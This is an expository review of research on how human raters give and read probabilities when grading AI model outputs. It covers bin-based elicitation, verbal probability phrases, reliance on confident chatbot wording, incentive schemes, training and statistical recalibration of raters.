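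In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) propose calculating the range from people's probabilities instead of asking for it directly. Their form divides all possible values into bins, and people give each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. The researcher then starts from the most likely bin and adds its neighbours until the total reaches 90%. If someone gives 8%, 23%, 48% and 21% to four neighbouring bins, the range includes the second and third bins and most of the fourth.

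In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. When they stated a 90% range directly, it contained the true temperature 74% of the time, and asking for two percentiles gave the same result. Ranges built from bins contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, direct ranges contained it 29% of the time and ranges built from bins 74%, still 16 points short of the target. Everyone in each experiment forecast nearly the same weather, so these percentages depend heavily on how typical that weather turned out to be. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single percentage.

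The middle of people's ranges was no closer to the true temperature when they filled in bins. In Pittsburgh, the bins helped by widening the average range from about 24 to 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bin format was producing the extra width. Someone who sees nine bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even those they consider impossible.

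Hu and Simmons tested whether people really became less confident. Participants made a best guess, some also described a distribution, and all estimated how likely their guess was to be right. Across ten experiments, describing a distribution usually raised confidence and otherwise made no difference, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. In an experiment on American football scores, participants estimated, on average, a 60.5% chance that their predictions were within five points of the true score, but only 37.7% were. Those who had described a distribution gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who had only made a guess. Most of the experiments also reproduced the earlier finding that describing a distribution widens people's ranges.

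If the ranges are wider because of the form, changing the form will change their width. In the Washington experiment, the width depended on the number of bins and how much they covered, although every version did better than asking for a range directly. A developer who needs ranges that contain the truth may not care why they are wider.

### Answers follow the bins

The probabilities people give also depend on the bins. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen show that people's answers are biased towards equal probabilities for the bins they are shown, an effect called partition dependence. They think people start by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. As in support theory, people give an outcome more total probability when the form splits it into more parts.

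Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the judgment as a mixture of the two influences. In simple form:

P(bin) = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × s

Here n is the number of bins, s is the probability the bin would get from the evidence alone, and w is the weight given to equal shares, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a rater has good reason to think a chatbot's answer contains few errors, and w is 0.3. Form A has bins for 0, 1, 2, 3–4, and 5 or more errors. Form B has bins for 0–2, 3–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 or more. Both forms have five bins, so each bin gets 0.3/5, or 6%, before the evidence is taken into account.

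| Errors in the answer | From the evidence alone | Answer on form A | Answer on form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 90% | 81% | 69% |
| 3–4 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 9% | 21% |

Five or more errors seem more than twice as likely on form B as on form A because form B splits that outcome into three bins, while form A uses one. A developer who collected only one set of answers could not detect this difference.

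With both sets, the developer could estimate w, which measures how much the bins influence the answers. Under the model, the two answers for "5 or more" differ by (3/5 − 1/5) × w. They differ by 12 points, so w is 0.3, and the developer can work back to 4%. The correction would be rougher with real raters, since w probably varies between people and questions.

Central banks face this problem when they ask households about inflation. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks people to divide 100% among ten bins, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. In *Measuring inflation expectations*, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) used two large experiments, one in the United States and one in Germany, to test how much the answers depend on these bins. Their 2023 working paper gives the American results, from about 1,300 people who each saw one of 13 sets of bins in December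 2021.

With the usual bins, the average forecast was 5.6%. Moving every bin boundary down four percentage points lowered it to 4.3%, and moving them all up four points raised it to 6.6%. With shifts of twelve points, the average ranged from −0.3% to 8.2%.

The −0.3% is partly due to how it was calculated. On that scale all positive inflation fell into a single open-ended bin, and one of the paper's methods treats everything in that bin as 4%. Even someone certain of 7% inflation would have counted as expecting 4%. But the average by that method was −0.5%, so many people must have put a lot of probability on falling prices, even though American prices had risen by about 7% in a year. They seem to have taken the bins as a hint about what was plausible.

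Doubling the width of the scale had an even clearer effect. The average standard deviation of individual distributions rose from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points, and disagreement, the spread of different people's average forecasts, rose from 3.5 to 6.3. Both increases came from the form and had nothing to do with the economy. Becker and colleagues warn that such surveys may report changes in uncertainty that never happened. A developer who changes the bins on a rating form between two rounds of labelling runs the same risk.

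Letting people set the scale avoids the need for fixed bins. In the method tested in *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025), people first state the lowest and highest inflation they expect, then use two sliders to adjust the mean and spread of a smooth curve (a beta distribution) between those limits. A representative American sample found this easier and more engaging than the New York Fed's bins. The curves also agreed better with people's single best forecasts and were much narrower than the distributions from the bins.

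The narrower curves could be an improvement if the Fed's wide bins made people seem more uncertain than they were. But the method starts by asking for a lowest and a highest value, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A beta curve also can't have two separate peaks between its limits, so it is a poor choice for a rater who thinks an answer is either nearly perfect or full of errors. It makes no sense for unordered categories such as trucks and vans.

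### Without a sample

Goldstein and Rothschild point out that their participants had seen the numbers only minutes earlier, whereas people usually rely on things they saw weeks or months ago. The task is harder for people who have to work out a distribution without having seen any data. Urminsky (2014), in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, asked people for the chance of each possible number of heads in ten coin flips, or for the same distribution in stories about football kicks and soft drink surveys. Participants knew that each flip had a 50% chance of heads, but not how often ten flips produce eight heads, for example.

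The participants' average answer was correctly centred on five heads out of ten, but gave far too much probability to extreme results. The variance, a measure of spread, averaged 4.9 instead of the correct 2.5. Building a histogram was no more accurate than typing numbers, so the visual format didn't make up for the lack of a sample. Business students who had taken a statistics course did better, but their variance was still 3.7.

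The same people did much better when Urminsky asked them for the heights of American men, although the correct distribution had almost the same shape. They had seen thousands of men, so they could draw on experience instead of reasoning from a rule. A content moderator who has seen thousands of posts and learned how they were eventually ruled on may have a similar advantage. A rater who reads one unfamiliar answer about tax law hasn't seen similar answers or learned how often they were right.

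A developer could give that rater a sample of 100 of the model's earlier answers, with the correct ones marked. Goldstein and Rothschild's results suggest that the rater would then describe the model's record quite well. But the developer could simply count the correct answers, so the rater's distribution would add little unless the rater also noticed something that set the new answer apart from the others.

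The evidence suggests that raters aren't good at predicting how other people will answer, even though they know many people. In one of their 2023 experiments, Hu and Simmons asked Mechanical Turk workers questions such as what percentage of the other participants preferred pizza to pasta. About 17% of the estimates were within five points of the truth, compared with about 11% expected from picking whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random. A developer who wants to know how opinions are spread would do better to ask raters for their own opinions than to ask each of them to guess the spread.

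## How do non-experts read uncertainty that others express?

A rater who grades a model's confidence must first interpret how confident the model sounds. Suppose two raters both think there is an 80% chance that a photograph shows a truck, and a chatbot says that it "likely" does. If one rater takes "likely" to mean 60% and the other takes it to mean 95%, the first will mark the chatbot as too doubtful and the second will mark it as too sure. Their grades would then train the model in opposite directions, even though they agree about the photograph.

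Percentages and pictures are more precise than words, but people misread them too. People also infer confidence from unintended signals, such as the length of an answer.

### What "likely" means

Organisations that publish forecasts have tried to fix the meanings of words such as "likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several official scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as 66–100% and "very likely" as 90–100%, while NATO defines "likely" as 60–90%.

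David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether the public reads the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. In one of these studies, described by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) in *Verbal probabilities*, people read eight sentences from climate reports and gave a number for each phrase. Some had a link to the official table but opened it only one time in eight, and 27% of their readings agreed with it. Others saw the official range in brackets after each phrase, and agreement was still only 40%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food safety manual, adds that Budescu's participants read high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher.

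The scale may explain some of the disagreement. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% counts as wrong, and few people would guess that "likely" officially includes everything up to 100%. Wintle and colleagues therefore used the American intelligence agencies' scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability that the writers of intelligence reports might have meant. The overlap between people's ranges and the official ones averaged 32% when they saw only the words and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. Putting the numbers in a pop-up or a separate table increased the overlap much less.

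The 66% understates how well readers' interpretations fit the scale, because readers also score lower when they give a narrower range than the official one. "Very unlikely", for example, officially means 5–20%. Someone who answers 8–17% is within that range but scores only 60%, because their answer covers 9 of its 15 percentage points.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature surveys which found that people differ widely in how they use a word like "likely", but that each person uses it in much the same way over time. If so, a developer could ask each rater what the word means to them and use that to interpret their answers. But the review also cites studies in which one person's reading changes with the context.

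The effect of context might be large, judging by avalanche warnings. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, the public's readings of "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, ten took it to mean 50% or less, and one thought an avalanche was "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would produce one. The paper suggests that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. A rater may likewise call a 10% chance of serious harm from medical advice "likely", but wouldn't say the same of a 10% chance that a photograph shows a truck.

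### People's words and models' words

Language models learn these phrases from human writing, so one might expect models to use them as people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 phrases from older studies, an average of 336 per phrase. The values run from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". They then had models include such phrases in their answers and tested whether the human values could separate right answers from wrong. The values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

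Duan and colleagues also estimated a value for each phrase and model from how often the model's answers were right. These values differed substantially from the human ones. Models often use words like "possible" to express much less doubt than people do, so a rater who reads such a word in the ordinary way would underestimate how sure the model is.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models interpreted uncertainty phrases in broadly the same way as people. A model can do this and still use a phrase for answers that are right more or less often than the phrase implies. The models in that research also assigned a phrase a higher probability when they believed the accompanying statement. If a developer replaced human raters with a model, the grades would therefore depend partly on whether the model believed the answer.

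### A 30% chance of what?

Percentages are less vague than words, but readers may not know what they are percentages of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain falls on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this meaning, compared with a fifth to a third in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those four cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

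These readings matter more for some decisions than for others. People who chose the correct meaning would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56% on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. But a patient may make a different choice if they misunderstand the risk of a drug. The paper describes a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from Prozac. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

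A chatbot that says it is "70% confident" in an answer with ten factual claims can cause the same confusion. The number could mean that 70% of such answers are entirely correct, that about seven of the ten claims are true, or that 70% of experts would agree. Raters who interpret the number differently will grade it differently. Developers can avoid this by having the model say that about 70 out of 100 answers like this one are correct in every detail.

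### Error bars, dots and animations

People may not know how to read a picture that shows a whole distribution. The most common format is the error bar, a line that marks a range around an average. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 96 people the average amounts of two chemicals, A and B, in many vials of seawater, with error bars that covered 95% of the vials. They asked how often a vial would contain more of B than of A. The right answer was about 75%, but more than half of the viewers answered about 50 points too low, which is about twice the error of someone who ignored the picture and guessed 50%.

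Hullman and colleagues instead use an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, here the amounts in a single vial. Viewers can count how often B is higher, so they don't have to combine two ranges in their heads. When people compared two or three quantities, they answered much more accurately with the animation than with error bars. For most questions about a single quantity, they were about equally accurate with either format.

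Counting frames takes time and introduces some random error. At the experiment's speed of 400 milliseconds a frame, a viewer sees 20 frames in eight seconds. If B is higher in 75% of all vials, an estimate from 20 frames will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Most people's estimates from error bars were much further off.

A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots, such as 20 dots worth 5% each. It resembles the balls in bins that Goldstein and Rothschild's participants stacked, except that the reader counts the dots instead of placing them. Dotplots suit questions about one quantity, such as the chance that an answer contains more than five errors. They help less with the chance that one answer has more errors than another, because the reader would have to compare every dot in one plot with every dot in the other. The animation shows that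 chance directly.

Showing uncertainty can also affect what people believe afterwards. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, asked people for their beliefs before and after seeing survey results, and calculated how far the results should have changed those beliefs. An animation of possible outcomes brought people closer to the calculated answer than a picture that showed no uncertainty. The comparison doesn't show whether error bars would have done the same.

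### Plain answers sound confident

Most chatbot answers contain no percentage or picture, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a trivia game about little-known capital cities. An AI agent called Marvin began an answer with words such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and players chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They never saw the city Marvin named, so they could judge only the wording.

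In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 25 players relied on an AI's answers nearly 90% of the time both when it worded them confidently and when it stated them plainly, as in "The answer is". When the AI hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that leaves out hedges therefore sounds about as sure as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues also found that raters tend to prefer answers without hedges.

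In a second version of the game, new groups played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. One group saw wording that matched Marvin's accuracy throughout. The other two saw misleading wording in five of the first 20 rounds and accurate wording in the last 30.

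| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good choices, first 20 rounds | Good choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded confident | 76% | 86% |
| Five correct answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

The group that never saw misleading wording made good choices 97% of the time overall. Players recovered fully from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence.

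Zhou and colleagues say the players who saw the early confident errors relied on Marvin too much, because they accepted 81% of its confident answers when only 66% were correct. But if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a player should accept every answer that has a 66% chance of being right. Someone who followed the wording would have made good choices about 75% of the time in those rounds, almost exactly the rate the players achieved. The harm was clearer later, when the wording had become perfectly reliable and players still didn't make full use of it. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring fifth of players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

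### What readers infer from an explanation

Real answers usually come with reasons, which might help readers spot mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using 301 people and answers from three models. Readers saw a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

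They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so very little of the models' information about which answers were wrong reached them.

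Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers picked similar numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. As with the hand-picked quiz questions, this can make people look overconfident, but it wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

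Length also misled readers. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations did not help readers spot errors, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for bare statements. A rater who grades confidence may therefore give an answer a high score because it is long, whether or not it is accurate.

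When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched its internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, though, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When readers rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

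### The same hedge in another language

Readers' reactions to hedges also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and had them play a similar trivia game in that language and in English, so each person's behavior could be compared across the two. People relied more on every kind of marked answer, including hedged ones, in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, which may be why readers take them less seriously.

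Rathi and colleagues combined these results with a test of how often models were wrong when they sounded certain. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

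The last row was calculated by multiplying the first two, not observed directly. The error rates come from exam-style questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and the calculation assumes that people can't recognise any of the errors. The difference in reliance is stronger evidence. A developer who uses English-speaking raters' reactions to teach a model how much to hedge can't assume that directly translated hedges will have the same effect in other languages.

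### Hedges in the right places

More frequent hedging makes readers more cautious, but it helps only if the hedged answers are the wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person described a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI partner chose one from 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants took the role of the person and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves, only 36% of which were correct.

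| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones at all. Describing the piece helped because people could check the description against what they had asked for. The researchers then used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

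A real system has to place hedges without access to the right answers. When Poelitz and colleagues instead added hedges wherever the AI's own probabilities were widely spread, acceptance of the hedged moves that were correct dropped from 87% to 49%. Of all the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% if the hedges had been placed at random. The AI's uncertainty carried almost no information about its errors on these moves, so the experiment shows the effect of uninformative hedges. A model whose uncertainty better separated right moves from wrong ones might still hedge usefully.

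### What feedback can teach

People can learn to correct a model's confidence if they find out how often it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second burst of coloured dots, followed by an AI's guess at the most common colour and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the guess was right and learned the answer immediately. The colours were actually equally common, so only the stated confidence could help them judge the guess.

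The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence was well-centred for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. In all three groups, participants' accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe how people read the AI's confidence with this formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the probability that the AI is right. A higher b means more trust overall, and a higher w means the participant responds more strongly to changes in stated confidence. At the start, b was about 0.6 and w about 0.69, so people read 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. By the end, they read 50% as about 13% when it came from the overconfident AI and about 92% when it came from the underconfident one.

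A fourth group had an AI that was wrong more often when it sounded surer. Many people never worked this out. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the group still made good judgments no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of people in each of the other groups.

These participants learned to adjust for the AI's overconfidence, while Zhou and colleagues' players didn't fully recover from it. One likely reason is that the dot-guessing AI was consistently overconfident but gave higher confidence ratings when it was right than when it was wrong, so people only had to raise the confidence level at which they trusted it. Marvin used the same confident phrases for right and wrong answers, and players weren't told when it later became reliable. Feedback can teach people to adjust for a steady bias, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with identical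 signals. What people learned earlier can also mislead them when the model changes.

Raters often get no feedback, because nobody has checked the answers they grade. Those who do get feedback may have to relearn how to interpret stated confidence for each model. Li and Steyvers didn't test whether people apply their adjustments to another AI, but a rater who has learned to read one model's "50%" as 13% could easily mark down a better-calibrated model for being too confident.

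## Can payment, training or statistical correction improve raters' probabilities?

Because raters seldom get feedback, they have little chance to improve their probabilities on their own. A developer could pay them for accuracy, train them, or correct their numbers afterwards. Payment has produced disappointing results in careful tests, and an hour of training improves raters' probabilities modestly. Statistical correction can do more, but only if the developer has enough items with known answers.

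### What a Brier payment is worth

The obvious scheme is a bonus that shrinks as the rater's Brier score rises. A rater who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 by saying so and 0.22 by saying 60%. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects

loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The rater can't change the first term. The second is zero only for an honest report, so the payment does reward honesty, but it grows with the square of the distortion, and small distortions cost almost nothing. Suppose the bonus is 20 cents per item multiplied by one minus the Brier score. The honest rater earns 15.8 cents on average and the one who says 60% earns 15.6. For that ten-point distortion to cost 10 cents, the top bonus would have to be $10 an item. (Developers can reward a model by the same rule, and training may pick up differences too small for a person to care about.)

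Risk aversion can further distort raters' reports. A rater who reports 50% earns 15 cents whatever happens, while one who reports 70% earns either 18.2 or 10.2 cents, so a risk-averse rater who believes 70% may report 50% or 60%.

Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to keep raters' caution about money from distorting the probabilities they report. The rule pays a fixed prize, and the report affects only the chance of winning it, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly.

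### When the incentives are explained

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule by telling students in Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for example eight in ten, and then asking them for the probability of red. The students only had to repeat the number, which left no room for error in the belief itself. The prize was $8.

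When the chance of red was 80%, a student who reported 80% had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. A student who reported 70% had a 91% chance if the urn was red and a 51% chance if it was blue, or 83% overall. Reporting 70% therefore lowered the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raised the chance of winning if the urn was blue by 15 points.

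Every group heard that honest reports gave the best chance of winning. They differed in what else they knew.

| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all urns | False reports when the chance of red was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The winning chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

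Students who could see exactly how the payment worked misreported about twice as often as those who couldn't. When they misreported, they were off by 17 points on average, mostly towards 50%. One explained afterwards that a report of 50% won the prize 75% of the time regardless of the urn. Another group started without the details but learned them from each round's results, and their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

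Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their report checks the calculations but doesn't add new participants.

Online raters seem to respond no better. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with a betting method and with simply asking. Both the binarized rule and the betting method produced larger errors than asking did, with the binarized rule producing the largest, and both took participants more time and effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, reports that people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the betting method but not under the binarized rule.

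Several earlier studies cited by Danz and colleagues did favour paid reports. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a better report. *Belief elicitation* (2015) compared five payment schemes with unpaid answers in a two-player game and found that the unpaid answers were just as accurate, but the paid ones better predicted people's own moves. That could matter to a developer who wants to model how sure raters feel, but it matters less to one who wants to know how often a claim is true.

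A pull towards 50% is also hard to notice in ordinary labelling. Most raters are somewhat overconfident, so a payment that moved their reports towards 50% would bring their average report closer to their accuracy, and the developer might conclude that the payment had made them better judges. Including a few items with known chances, like the urns, would reveal the distortion. Danz and colleagues' results also suggest a simple precaution: telling raters truthfully that honest reports pay best, and giving the formula only on request. One of the 60 students who got this treatment asked for the formula.

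### Betting on a jackhammer

With betting, raters make a series of simple choices without seeing the formula behind them. Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues tried this on a real labelling task in *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (2022). They asked 300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to listen to 20 ten-second recordings of street noise and say whether each contained a jackhammer. Half of the recordings did, usually alongside drilling or an idling engine, which sound similar.

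A third of the workers answered only yes or no. Another third also stated their confidence, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The rest made five choices for each recording. Each time, they could bet on their own answer, winning a bonus if it was right, or enter a lottery for the same bonus. The chance of winning the lottery rose from 50% to 90% across the five choices. Someone who is 65% sure should bet on their own answer over the 60% lottery but take the 70% lottery, so the point where a worker switched indicated their confidence. Only 2.2% of the sets of choices were inconsistent.

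Both groups that gave their confidence got more of the yes-or-no answers right than the group that didn't, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Méndez Méndez and colleagues suggest that the extra question made workers reconsider their answers, which they could still change. The confidence questions added roughly 10% to the time taken by the group that bet, and the improvement was about as large as that from adding a second worker to every recording.

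The benefit of betting was less clear. For individual workers, stated confidence separated the recordings slightly better than bets did, though the difference was borderline. When the researchers averaged across many workers, bets separated the recordings better. All three groups could earn a bonus for correct answers, so the experiment compares paying for confidence with just asking for it.

The study also didn't test calibration. Its measure depends on how well the probabilities rank recordings with a jackhammer above those without one, so moving every probability halfway towards 50% wouldn't change the result. Betting may have improved the rankings without improving calibration.

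The step-by-step format probably helped. In laboratory experiments, *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two versions of the same betting scheme, one in which people declared a number and another, called a "clock", in which they reached it step by step. The clock was more accurate when enough participants were naive about the scheme, partly because more of them chose the option that was best for them.

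### Payment without an answer key

Paying raters for their bets requires knowing the correct answer, such as whether a recording contains a jackhammer. Méndez Méndez and colleagues knew the answers because they had mixed the sounds themselves. For real recordings, they suggest slipping in some with known answers and paying only for bets on those.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out which check questions are best for raters who compare chatbot replies. In their model, a company can't observe a rater's effort and pays a bonus if the rater passes a hidden test. The model implies that check questions should look like normal ones and have nearly certain answers. In their experiments with online workers, such questions revealed careless work better than the usual instructions to tick a particular box.

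Check items with nearly certain answers are suitable for testing raters' effort but not their calibration. If only clear items count towards the bonus, raters gain nothing by being honest about doubtful ones and may even gain by exaggerating. A rater who is 60% sure of an item, and knows that it affects the bonus only if most people find it easy, has reason to trust a first impression more than usual and report a higher number. Check items for confidence should therefore come at random from the ordinary work, including hard cases, whose answers are expensive to establish.

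Some questions have no checkable answer at all, such as whether a reply is rude. For these the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

score = ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average over all the raters. Suppose 30% call the reply rude and the average prediction was 20%. Those who said "rude" score ln(1.5), or about 0.41, and those who said "not rude" score ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters take them seriously.

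Raters can expect higher scores for honest answers because people reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence about others. Someone who finds the reply rude expects more people to agree than someone who doesn't. A rater who finds it rude should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common "rude" will be, and an answer that is more common than predicted earns a positive score. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. The score heavily penalised people who claimed to know the made-up ones, and people answered more truthfully when their pay depended on the score.

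The proof relies on strong assumptions. *Collective Revelation* notes that people's opinions must behave like independent random draws from a distribution that everybody knows. Prelec's formal result also assumes a large group, whereas a labelling project may have five raters per item. The workers in Hu and Simmons's pizza-or-pasta experiment guessed other people's answers little better than chance, so the predicted shares could be mostly noise.

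Even when the truth serum works, it only makes raters report what they think. If most raters believe that potatoes come from Ireland, they will say so. This is enough for a developer who wants to know how opinions are distributed, but it doesn't turn opinions about facts into calibrated probabilities.

### An hour of training

The best evidence for training comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the organisers assigned some of them to a course in probabilistic reasoning. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control group in each of four years. Mellers et al. (2014) found that training improved both calibration and resolution, the forecasters' term for discrimination.

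An improvement of that size would lower a group's Brier score from 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. If all of it came from calibration, it would be equivalent to removing a uniform overconfidence of 11 to 15 percentage points. The actual change in calibration must have been smaller, because some of the improvement came from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to labelling. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analysed 743 of the forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge. They could spend an evening on one question, look up how often similar events had happened, and revise their forecast when the news changed. A rater may have half a minute to decide whether a photograph shows a truck. Looking for comparable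 past cases is little use in that task, though it might help a rater who has an hour to check a long answer about tax law.

Practice with feedback comes closer to what raters would need. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions per session, then showed them how well calibrated they had been. People's calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over only partly to other kinds of question. This suggests giving raters one session of practice with feedback on items like those they will label, and another when the task changes. The developer again needs a few hundred items with known answers, and could use the same items to correct raters' probabilities without training anyone.

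### Correcting confidence by agreement

Recalibrating a rater against checked items is simple in principle but takes a lot of data. If a rater said 80% on 100 checked items, the observed frequency will typically differ from the rater's long-run frequency by about 4 points by chance, and with 20 items by about 9. Fitting one correction for all raters takes less data, but it adjusts cautious and overconfident raters in the same way. Because of the hard-easy effect, the correction also holds only for items with a similar mix of difficulty.

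Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried to correct individual raters without checked answers, using each rater's agreement with the others as a substitute for accuracy. In one of their datasets, up to three raters labelled each of 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, hesitant or irrelevant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Suppose a rater calls a tweet anti-vaccine with a confidence of 4. The method first converts that confidence to a probability, with 5 as 100%, 4 as 90% and so on down to 60%. Wu and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best results of those they tried.

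Next, the method treats the 90% as evidence about a label that started with a one in four chance, since there are four labels:

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%

The third step uses the rater's record. Suppose this rater called a tweet anti-vaccine 80% of the time when another rater did, and 10% of the time when the others did not. Then "anti-vaccine" from this rater is eight times as likely when the label fits as when it doesn't, so the odds rise from 3:1 to 24:1, a probability of 96%. For a rater whose two rates were 60% and 30%, the odds would only double, to 6:1, or 86%. The method skips this step when raters share too few items to estimate these rates.

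The remaining 4% goes to the rater's second choice, or is split equally among the other three labels if there is none. The method then averages the soft labels of all raters who saw the tweet.

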